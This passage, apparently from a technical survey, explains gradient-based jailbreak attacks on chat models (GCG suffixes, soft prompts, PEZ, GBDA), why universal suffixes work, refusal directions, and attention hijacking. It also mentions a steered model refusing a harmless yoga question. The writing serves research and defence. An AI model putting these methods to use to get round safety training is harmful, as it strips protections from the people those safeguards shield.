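An attacker with access to the model's weights can avoid searching over discrete tokens by optimizing the embeddings directly. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that match no actual tokens. Zou and colleagues report from informal experience that building adversarial attacks this way is "relatively trivial". Each embedding in Vicuna-7B has 4,096 numbers, so gradient descent can adjust 81,920 numbers together in a 20-token soft prompt, more than half as many as in a 224-by-224 colour image.

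Nobody can type a soft prompt into a chat window, and rounding it to real tokens usually ruins it. In the example, the best soft prompt is at $(-0.25,0.5)$. The nearest token is at $(0,0)$, where the search started, so rounding loses the entire gain. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that replacing a well-trained soft prompt with its nearest tokens makes it much worse. Two methods are meant to keep the convenience of continuous search and still produce words.

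Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, stores a soft prompt but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. With the original four tokens and steps of 0.1 times the gradient, a search that rounds after every step stays at $(0,0)$, as in the earlier example. PEZ keeps the unrounded position, so the small steps add up. After four steps, the soft prompt is at $(-0.4,0.8)$, closest to the token at $(-1,1)$. But the loss at that token is higher than at the start. The gradient there is $(-3,2)$, so the next step takes the soft prompt back to $(-0.1,0.6)$, closest to $(0,0)$ again. PEZ therefore avoids getting stuck at one token, but it can move back and forth between tokens without improving.

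*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, a method that learns a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. During the search, the model receives a blend of all token embeddings at each position, weighted by randomly perturbed versions of these probabilities. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them. A temperature setting controls how close each blend comes to a single token. At the end, GBDA draws real tokens according to the probabilities.

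A blend of tokens can lower the loss even when no single token in it does. An equal mix of the old token at $(0,0)$ and a new one at $(-1,1)$ is the point $(-0.5,0.5)$, where the loss is 0.5 lower than at the old token. A random draw from this mix gives either the old token, which leaves the loss unchanged, or the new one, which raises it by 1. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples may fail even when the optimization has succeeded, so they draw many and stop at the first that works.

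Both methods worked well for their original purposes. GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5% by attacking each story separately. PEZ found eight-token descriptions of pictures that an image generator could use to produce similar pictures. On photographs from the web, these descriptions scored about as well as those from a tool that used up to 77 tokens.

### The 2023 comparison

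Zou and colleagues tested GBDA, PEZ, AutoPrompt and GCG on the same task, which was to find 20 tokens that made a chat model output a specific harmful string. They used 100 strings, averaging 16 tokens each, and ran each method for 500 steps. An output either matches the string or does not, so the test needs no judge and the result depends only on the search and the model.

The table below also gives the success rate of each method's universal suffix on the 100 new requests.

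| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Universal suffix, Vicuna-7B | Universal suffix, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

GBDA and PEZ produced no exact match on either model, even when each kept the best of 16 random starts per string. On Vicuna, GCG outperforms AutoPrompt at this task, but their universal suffixes tie. This is because controlling every word of a reply takes a stronger search than getting Vicuna to agree.

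The two right-hand columns concern universality. A researcher in 2023 who had only PEZ and GBDA would have found no universal suffix that worked well, and might have concluded that Llama-2 wasn't vulnerable to one. Carlini and colleagues had warned against this inference a month earlier, based on their brute-force test. A failed attack on an image model is better evidence of robustness, though still not proof, because simple gradient methods usually work on images.

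### Later gains

Research since 2023 has mostly kept GCG's basic loop and improved parts of it. *TROPT*, *TAO-Attack* and others study how the search ranks, samples and tests candidates, and several examine why the gradient ranks them so poorly.

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* observes that if the gradient predicted the effect of token swaps perfectly, the search would need to test only one candidate per step. Images do not have this prediction problem, but the paper compares it to one that image attackers know well, the gap between the gradient of their own classifier and that of a target they cannot inspect. Adapting two image-attack techniques developed for that gap raised the share of exact target matches on Llama-2 from 54% for GCG to 87%. The attack success rate rose from 38% to 68% for suffixes made for one request and from 27% to 60% for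 universal suffixes.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) gives a different diagnosis, that the dot product used to rank candidates rewards long jumps as well as good directions. In the example, a token at $(-4,0)$ would get an estimate of −4 and rank above the one at $(-1,1)$, although its direction is much further from the one in which the loss falls fastest. The token at $(-4,0)$ would actually raise the loss by 28. The paper therefore proposes ranking by direction first and handling step size separately.

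Other work reduces the computation needed. According to *Mask-GCG* (2025), researchers have used a smaller draft model to screen candidates, added momentum (which carries over part of earlier gradients), and changed several tokens at once. *Mask-GCG* itself finds and removes suffix tokens that contribute little, while keeping the attack effective. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) runs many short searches and continues selected suffixes, instead of doing one long run. *Claudini* (2026) automates the research itself and describes the resulting algorithms as state of the art.

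The gains are hard to add up because the studies use different models, budgets and judges. *TROPT* (2026) provides what it describes as the first controlled comparison of the optimizers, with the same target and a shared set-up. It includes two variants of GCG, MAC and PAL. MAC adds momentum, and PAL only slightly changes how GCG samples candidates, which the paper takes as a sign that results are sensitive to tuning. The methods ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94) when the researchers attacked four embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search engines. So an optimizer's strength seems to depend more on how it handles tokens than on the kind of model it attacks.

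A better search can still fail on some models. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, but still tests the candidates exactly. Wherever its suffixes worked at all, they worked substantially better than random ones, which suggests that a rough shortlist can be good enough. But on Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the predicted gradient, the exact gradient and random suffixes all scored 0% on the JailbreakBench benchmark. Qwen3-4B may resist such suffixes, or the search may have been too weak to find ones that work, the same ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues faced with Vicuna.

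### How large are the two search spaces?

The number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify an attack measures how many possible attacks there are. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits, so a 20-token suffix takes about 300 bits, and there are about $10^{90}$ such suffixes. A universal perturbation limited to 10 levels in either direction can shift each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by one of 21 amounts, from −10 to +10. Each shift takes about 4.4 bits, so the whole perturbation takes about 660,000 bits, about 2,200 times as many as the suffix.

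Suffixes are harder to search than images, even though there are far fewer of them. No computer can try $10^{90}$ suffixes, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which ones will work. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient downhill.

A limit of 300 bits does not rule out universal suffixes either. Suppose that a random suffix has a one in a thousand chance of working on any given request, independently of whether it works on others. Each added request then uses up about 10 bits, and after about 30 requests the expected number of suffixes that work on all of them falls below one. An image pattern could satisfy about 66,000 such requirements. But a suffix found under these assumptions would work on only one in a thousand new requests. The suffix that Zou and colleagues found for Llama-2 using 25 requests worked on 84 of 100 others, so its successes cannot be independent. Whatever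 makes it work on one request also makes it work on most others, so each further request uses up far fewer than 10 bits.

The suffix is also easier to find because it only has to get the model to comply, since each request already determines most of its answer. An untargeted universal perturbation has an easy goal too.

A small search space may help an attack carry over to new inputs, since a suffix is less able than an image pattern to overfit the examples used to find it. This might partly explain why 25 requests were enough to find a suffix, while image patterns have often needed hundreds or thousands of pictures. Wen and colleagues saw a related effect in PEZ, where longer prompts always fitted the model used in the search better, but beyond about 16 tokens they no longer produced better pictures from the image generator. The evidence for suffixes is only suggestive, because the AdvBench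 requests resemble each other more than ImageNet photographs do.

The search also seems to have many effective solutions. Wallace and colleagues restarted their trigger search from several random points and reached a similar loss each time. If *Mask-GCG* can remove tokens from a suffix without weakening it, a successful attack does not need all 300 bits.

### Control per bit: Fort's experiments

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control with a given amount of input. He changed activations (the internal vectors a model computes for each token) immediately after the embedding layer, which amounts to replacing the first few tokens with a soft prompt. He chose a random sequence of target tokens and used gradient descent, with no limit on the size of the change, to make the model produce exactly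 that sequence.

The longest sequence that the attack could force half of the time grew in proportion to the number of positions the attacker controlled. Fort writes the relation as

$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of positions, $f$ is the fraction of the numbers in each vector that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of different texts on which the same change must work, each with its own random target. The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that the attacker can determine by controlling one position. For Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, $\kappa$ was about 24. For a version with 1.4 billion parameters, it was between 119 and 128, depending on the experiments used for the estimate.

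For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M with real tokens, using a greedy search that tried every token in the vocabulary at each position from left to right. The search needed about 12 input tokens to force one output token and 33 to force four. On average, one input token controlled 0.12 output tokens, so the attack on activations was about 200 times stronger per position.

Much of that difference disappears when Fort counts bits. A position in Pythia-70M has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one of its 50,304 tokens takes 15.6 bits. Dividing the bits that the attacker controls by the bits of output they determine gives what Fort calls attack resistance:

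| Attack on Pythia-70M | Bits controlled per position | Output tokens forced per position | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 8,192 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Tokens | 15.6 | 0.12 | 8.3 |

The token attack is weaker overall but 2.6 times more efficient per bit. Fort finds the higher efficiency plausible because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. He concludes that splitting text into tokens is a powerful defence because it leaves the attacker little to control.

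Fort uses these results to support the broader hypothesis that adversarial examples exist because the input has many more dimensions than the output. An ImageNet classifier takes in 150,528 numbers and chooses among 1,000 labels, so the region of inputs for each label is likely to border many others close to any given picture. As the attacker demands longer outputs, the number of possible answers grows until their regions no longer all meet near a typical input, and the attack fails. The linear relation between input and output fits this account. So does the attack resistance of the five Pythia models, which stays between 15 and 25 input bits per output bit even though the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest.

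The evidence that dimension is the main cause is weaker than the formula suggests. Phi-1, a Microsoft model, has vectors as long as those of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but attacking it takes three times as many input bits per output bit. Something other than dimension, perhaps training, must account for the difference. The agreement between tokens and activations also depends partly on how Fort counts bits. He suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each number. If Pythia-70M used only 6, the attack on activations would need about 8 input bits per output bit, almost exactly the figure for tokens. If it used fewer than 6, attacking activations would be more efficient than attacking tokens.

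The token figure also depends on the strength of the search. Fort's greedy search made a single pass through the positions and never revised an earlier choice, so a better search might force more output with the same tokens. At his rate, 20 tokens would control two or three output tokens, yet GCG made Vicuna reproduce strings averaging 16 tokens 88% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, because Zou and colleagues' targets were English sentences, which are much more predictable than random tokens, and Vicuna is a larger model trained to follow instructions. Fort reports that using ordinary language made little difference in his first experiments, but he gives no figures.

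Fort's attacks also differ from the original adversarial images because they have no size limit. They show how much an attacker can dictate with complete control of a few positions, so they resemble adversarial patches more than faint noise. The hypothesis, however, is about wrong answers close to ordinary inputs, and Fort lists perturbations of limited size among the experiments still to be done.

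For universal attacks, the division by $n$ is the most important part of the formula. If one change has to force eight unrelated outputs on eight texts, each output can be only an eighth as long as it could be for a single text. A universal suffix avoids this limit because its targets are related, and in the Llama-2 experiment one suffix for many requests even did better than separate suffixes. Counting dimensions can show how much an attacker could control, but it doesn't explain why a change found on a few inputs should work on inputs not used in the search.

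## Why one attack works on many inputs

A change that works on inputs not used to find it must exploit something those inputs share. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for image classifiers. They argued that every image lies close to a decision boundary and that the boundaries near different images tend to face the same way, so one well-chosen change can move many images across.

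### Boundaries that face the same way

For an image $x$, let $r(x)$ be the shortest change that alters its label. Its length is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. Random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long to change the label, because a random vector in $d$ dimensions has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along any given direction. In the 2016 paper, the length of this noise is about 20,000 for most ImageNet pictures. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388 and the nearest boundary is only about 50 away, a thousandth of the average image's norm.

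The universal perturbation had a norm of 2,000, while random noise needs about 20,000 to have the same effect. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could do much better than random noise, so the boundaries must have directions in common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then measured how much the directions agree. The vector $r(x)$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces. They computed it for $n$ validation images, scaled each vector to length 1, and placed the results side by side as the columns of a matrix:

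$$N=\left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ show how many different directions the columns cover. Their squares always add up to $n$, but how that total is divided depends on the columns. If three columns all point the same way, the singular values are 1.73, 0 and 0. If they are at right angles to each other, the values are 1, 1 and 1. If two point the same way and the third is at right angles to them, the values are 1.41, 1 and 0.

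For the network CaffeNet, the singular values of the matrix of boundary directions fell much faster than those of a matrix of random directions. Most of the boundary directions therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

To test whether this subspace helps an attacker, the team drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used in the calculation. The table compares this vector with the two other perturbations of the same norm.

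| Perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000 | Share of CaffeNet's labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole space | 10% |
| Random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Optimized universal perturbation | 85% |

A rough calculation shows why the subspace matters. A perturbation crosses a flat boundary when its component towards the boundary is longer than the distance, which is about 50. For a random vector of length 2,000 in the whole space, the component in that direction is typically about 2,000/388, or 5, which is far too short. In a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the direction towards the boundary, it is typically 2,000/10, or 200, which is long enough, but it points away from the boundary half the time. Under these assumptions, the vector would cross for about 40% of images, close to the measured 38%. The agreement is partly luck, since the same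 calculation predicts almost no success for a random vector from the whole space, which in fact changed 10% of labels. Some images must lie much closer to a boundary than the typical 50.

The argument from singular values does not account for the sign of the push. Reversing a column of $N$ leaves the singular values unchanged, so they do not show whether boundaries face the same way or opposite ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mention the extreme case of a linear classifier with two labels, where every column of $N$ lies on one line. To change label, images with one label have to move one way along that line and images with the other label have to move the opposite way. A single push can therefore fool the classifier on only one of the two groups, even though the directions are perfectly correlated.

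The optimized perturbation's 85% fooling rate shows that a single direction, with the same sign, works against CaffeNet on most images. The singular values alone don't explain why, and the 2016 paper describes the shared subspace as only part of the cause. The subspace does offer a good explanation for how a few hundred images can be enough to find the perturbation, because an attacker choosing among perhaps 100 useful directions needs fewer examples than one choosing among 150,000.

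### Perturbations as features

A rival explanation focuses on the perturbation instead of the boundaries. Ilyas and colleagues proposed it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and Zhao, Li and colleagues extended it to language models in *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024). A feature here is a pattern that helps a classifier predict a label, whether or not a person can see it. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images until a classifier gave them chosen wrong labels, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new classifier still did well on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that do predict the labels, although people could not see them.

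Each of those alterations was made for a single image. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), which describes the image as acting like noise added to the perturbation, applies the idea to universal perturbations. In this account, one perturbation works on most images because it contains a feature strong enough to outweigh whatever the image shows.

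The two accounts predict different wrong labels. If a perturbation only pushes each image over its nearest boundary, the images should end up with many different labels, depending on their neighbours. If the perturbation is a strong feature, most images should receive the label associated with it. The dominant labels in the 2016 experiments fit the second account better. So does the perturbation's length of 2,000, which is about 40 times the typical distance to a boundary, although much of that length may lie in directions that don't affect a particular image.

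The accounts are compatible, however. A pattern that raises the "sea lion" score of almost every photograph moves those photographs towards the "sea lion" region, so the boundaries of that region must face roughly the same way near many different images. The shared subspace may be a geometric description of strong features.

### Suffixes from a single request

Zou and colleagues found a universal jailbreak suffix by searching on 25 requests together. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a suffix optimized on a single request can also be universal. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried each of the 50 suffixes on all 50 requests, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

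Each model has three success rates. The individual rate uses each suffix only on its own request. The average rate covers every suffix on every request. The best rate is the highest that any single suffix reached across all 50 requests. On Llama-2, the individual rate was 34% and the best rate was 88%. On Llama-3, they were 2% and 18%.

Even the average rate was higher than the individual rate, so a suffix made for a different request was more likely to succeed than one made for the request itself. Huang and colleagues had expected the reverse, based on the work on images.

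The researchers chose the best suffix by its score on the same 50 requests, which inflates its success rate, but not by enough to explain the 88%. If every suffix worked on half of all requests, the luckiest of 50 suffixes would score about 66% on a test of 50 requests. Some of the Llama-2 suffixes must therefore be more universal than others.

Huang and colleagues offer three reasons for the reversed order. First, GCG's results vary a lot between runs, which they confirmed by repeating searches with ten random seeds, and choosing the best suffix takes advantage of that variation. If the search always found the best possible suffix for a request, no suffix made for another request could beat it, at least on the loss. Second, the request used in the search matters. Over ten runs, the five most productive requests gave significantly better suffixes than the five least productive ones. Third,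 the search may get stuck when it aims at one particular affirmative opening, making a similar but less direct goal easier to reach.

However, fewer than 10% of single-request suffixes are strongly universal, according to Huang and colleagues. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured how universality varies across a much larger collection. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, each optimized on a single AdvBench request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests, for a total of almost 900,000 prompts. A classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark graded each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of 0.65 or more as successes.

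Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. A rate of 2% is low, but it still means about 15 requests besides the one used in the search. The 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches, because Ben-Tov and colleagues also collected suffixes from intermediate steps. Many of the suffixes are therefore closely related, and the spread in their success rates is weaker evidence of how independent searches vary than the number 1,200 suggests.

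Universality also depends heavily on the model. In a smaller comparison with ten requests and three random seeds, the average single-request suffix worked on 35% of requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% on Gemma2-2B, and 2% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Where the suffix acts

Because the suffixes varied widely in how universal they were, Ben-Tov and colleagues could study what the more universal ones do differently inside the model. A language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. One token can influence another only through attention, so blocking attention between two groups of tokens shows whether that influence matters.

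The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and cut the attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that follows it. Cutting the suffix off from the few chat template tokens between the user's message and the reply made the attack fail almost every time. Cutting it off from the words of the reply made the attack fail only occasionally.

GCG suffixes influence more than the first words of the reply, although the search optimizes only those words. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the suffixes work only by making the model begin with an affirmative word. They wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves, and cutting the same route still made the attack fail more than 60% of the time for most suffixes. With the opening already in place, GCG suffixes also got more harmful answers than a meaningless suffix.

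They also ran the experiment in the other direction, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the model then answered the harmful request, although its prompt still contained the suffix that had failed. Also copying the outputs for the first few words of the reply raised the success rate a little. The template tokens are therefore necessary for these attacks and, in most cases, sufficient.

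That locates the effect but does not explain why some suffixes are more universal. For this, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly the suffix dominates the last template token. Let $Y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes to the attention output at that position in one layer, and let $Y$ be the sum of all the contributions. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in T}Y_i\big)\cdot Y}{\|Y\|_2^2}.$$

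The scores of all tokens add up to 1. If the request contributes $(1,0)$ and the suffix $(1,2)$, the total is $(2,2)$, whose squared length is 8. The suffix then scores $(1\cdot2+2\cdot2)/8 = 0.75$, and the request scores 0.25.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high on dominance as any other kind of added text in the comparison, which included random words, harmless facts, style instructions, and handwritten jailbreak instructions. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output and the harmful request for almost none, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking. The handwritten instructions work without the same degree of hijacking, so strong hijacking may be particular to optimized suffixes and cannot be the general reason that one jailbreak works on many requests.

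They then averaged each suffix's dominance over 30 requests and compared it with the suffix's universality. In layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation across 350 suffixes was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The interval is probably too narrow, because suffixes from the same search are not independent. A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the universality ranks. In the best layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 across 100 suffixes.

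Dominance could also be a result of success, if a model that is about to comply pays more attention to the suffix. To check this, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only attempts that ended in refusal, and the more universal suffixes still had higher dominance. The relationship also held with a single random request instead of the 30.

A suffix can outweigh the user's request so heavily that the request nearly vanishes from the final template token, yet the reply can still address it. This is probably because the score describes only the point just before the reply begins, when the model is settling on a refusal or an answer. Once the model is writing, each new word can draw on the request directly through attention. By contrast, an image classifier gives its whole answer in one step, so a perturbation that outweighs the image also replaces the answer.

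### The refusal direction

If a suffix can switch a model from refusing to answering, the model must represent that choice in some form. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this representation in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens after the instruction. For each layer and template position, they computed the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They then used separate validation instructions to pick the difference that best controlled refusal.

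To remove the direction, they took the chosen vector scaled to length 1, $\hat r$, and subtracted from every activation $x$ the part that lies along it:

$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x).$$

For example, if $\hat r$ is $(0.6,0.8)$ and $x$ is $(5,0)$, the part along $\hat r$ has length 3, and $x'$ is $(3.2,-2.4)$, which has no part along $\hat r$. Removing the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the original vector in one layer made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

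Arditi and colleagues then examined an adversarial suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. For 128 harmful requests, the activation at the last token had a large component along the refusal direction, with or without a random suffix. The adversarial suffix reduced this component to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead.

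This agrees with what Ben-Tov and colleagues found on other models. But Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns one suffix on one small model. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

Later work favours the view that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. On this view, a universal suffix only has to break the link between recognising harm and refusing, without disguising each harmful request.

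In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues found such a link in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many simpler components called features. Yeo and colleagues searched for the features that cause refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the rest were specific to particular categories.

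Changing the shared features got past refusals much more often than changing the category-specific ones, even on requests from the category in question. Suppressing the category-specific features reduced activity in the shared ones by about half on both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% on Gemma and 19% on Llama. Recognizing a particular kind of harm therefore seems to feed into a common refusal mechanism, which is the natural target for a universal attack.

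Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on both models, so they could not test this on GCG suffixes. They instead used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, which cut the activity of the shared refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. Ben-Tov and colleagues made successful GCG suffixes for the same two models. This only partly conflicts with the finding that GCG was ineffective, because the average suffix in the smaller comparison succeeded on only 11% and 2% of requests. The low averages also mean that the analysis of universal GCG suffixes relies largely on the few strong ones.

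Searches that reward a suffix's dominance, or penalise activity along the refusal direction, have generally produced more universal suffixes. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation. Damping the dominance also weakens the attacks.

### How single is the single direction?

The claim that one direction controls refusal has not held up in its simplest form. Work that *Minionese* summarizes finds families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refused requests ranged from hate speech and help with crime to requests that are too vague to answer or that assume the model has a body. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly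 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of the requests it should refuse and more of the harmless ones, until it refused almost everything. Only the style of the refusals differed, with some directions leading to moral objections and others to short expressions of confusion.

The directions were less interchangeable for removing refusal, which is what an attacker wants to do. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and counted how many previously refused requests the model now answered. They compared this with the count after removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

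| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal removed | Mixed direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |

The mixed direction works well because different kinds of refusal share a large component, and averaging over many kinds isolates it. A similar effect may explain why searching on many requests makes a suffix more effective. A search on one request can lower the loss by exploiting something specific to that request, while a search on 25 requests favours whatever lowers refusal for all of them. The singular vectors of the image classifier similarly pick out directions that many images share.

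### Suffixes made from harmless examples

If adversarial suffixes work like strong features, a feature unrelated to harm might also override a refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested this by making suffixes from only harmless material. They had Llama-2 answer 1,000 ordinary instructions either as a poem or as a structured list of points, and used GPT-4 to discard harmful or poor answers. Then, using the same kind of average loss as the other universal attacks, they searched for a single suffix that makes a model answer in the chosen format.

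On Llama-2, both suffixes changed the format of about 87% of the answers to 500 new harmless instructions, as they were optimized to do. Zhao and colleagues then appended them to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and used GPT-4-turbo to judge the answers. Each suffix also has a soft-prompt version.

| Suffix | Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | Mistral-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| List format, real tokens | 67.8% | 88.3% |
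| Poem format, real tokens | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| List format, soft prompt | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Poem format, soft prompt | 3.8% | 89.0% |

On Llama-2, a suffix found without using any harmful requests got harmful answers to two thirds of those tested, while the poem suffix got none. A suffix can therefore be a universal feature and still fail to jailbreak a model. Mistral is the weaker test because, as Zhao and colleagues note, its safety training is weak, and it may have answered some of these requests without any suffix.

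To find out why the two formats differ, the researchers compared internal vectors for the request alone, the suffix alone and the two together, much as the 2020 analysis did with images and perturbations. On Llama-2, the combined vector for the poem suffix (in its soft-prompt version) correlated at 0.95 with that of the request alone, so the request still determined the response. For the list suffix, the combined vector correlated more strongly with that of the suffix alone (0.78) than with that of the request. A format overrides a refusal only if it outweighs the request at the end of the prompt, where Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that GCG suffixes dominate.

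It is less clear why a list outweighs a harmful request and a poem does not. One possibility is that models rarely refuse in a list of steps, whereas instructions often take that form. The jailbreak suffixes of Wang and Qi also tended to produce a fixed layout, such as numbered steps, which supports a connection between layout and compliance.

Zhao and colleagues also searched for suffixes using harmful requests and answers, then appended them to harmless instructions to see what else they did. Some had a recognisable side effect, such as making the model repeat itself or turning its answers towards basic programming, while others had none that the researchers could identify. They admit that such a suffix may contain no feature or may contain one they failed to recognise, which makes the general claim that jailbreak suffixes are features difficult to refute. The evidence is much better for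 the narrower claim that some features unrelated to harm can override a refusal.

The 2019 triggers worked because of dataset artefacts, and a list format may work on chat models for a similar reason. Lists may be correlated with answering in the training data, even though the format gives no logical reason to accept a harmful request.

### One decision instead of a thousand labels

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels, so a universal perturbation must push images as different as a goldfish, a teapot and a fire engine across a decision boundary in the same direction. A chat model's response to a harmful request is closer to a choice between complying and refusing, and the requests that interest an attacker all start on the refusing side.

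A jailbreak suffix only has to push requests from refusal toward answering, so the sign of the push is not a problem. The suffix also moves harmless requests further from refusal, but that doesn't matter to the attacker. If a single boundary separates refusing from answering, a push that takes one harmful request across it also moves the others toward it. Universality should therefore be less surprising for refusals than for image labels.

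A common boundary also helps explain the results of Huang and colleagues. If each input had its own boundary, an attack made for that input would have a clear advantage. Sharing a boundary shrinks this advantage, so how well each search happened to go can matter more than the request it used.

Yet most of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made are far from universal. If refusal were one decision and each successful suffix switched it off, every successful suffix would work on all requests. A single decision can still account for the finding if harmful requests lie at different distances from the refusal boundary. Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal score is above 1, and three requests score 3, 6 and 9. A suffix that lowers every score by 4 gets past refusal for the first request only, while one that lowers every score by 10 gets past it for all three. The strength of the suffix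 then determines how universal it is, which fits the correlation between dominance and universality.

The extended account predicts that a strong suffix should work on every request that a weaker one works on, so trying several suffixes should gain nothing over using the strongest. Zou and colleagues, however, found that several suffixes together succeeded on more requests to GPT-4 than the best single one. Chance could explain part of the difference, since every suffix is another try. But Joad and colleagues found separate directions for different kinds of refusal, which suggests another reason. A suffix may weaken the component that all refusals share and also some components that only certain requests activate, and two equally strong suffixes can differ in which of these request-specific components they weaken.

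## Transfer: does one attack work on other models?

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep the weights private, so an attacker who needs gradients has to search for an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one. Early experiments on images suggested that attacks could transfer this way.

### Image networks trained on the same photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each of six networks, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, then added it to validation images and tested the other five networks on them. Each row of the table gives one perturbation's fooling rates on all six networks.

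| Perturbation found on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
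| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

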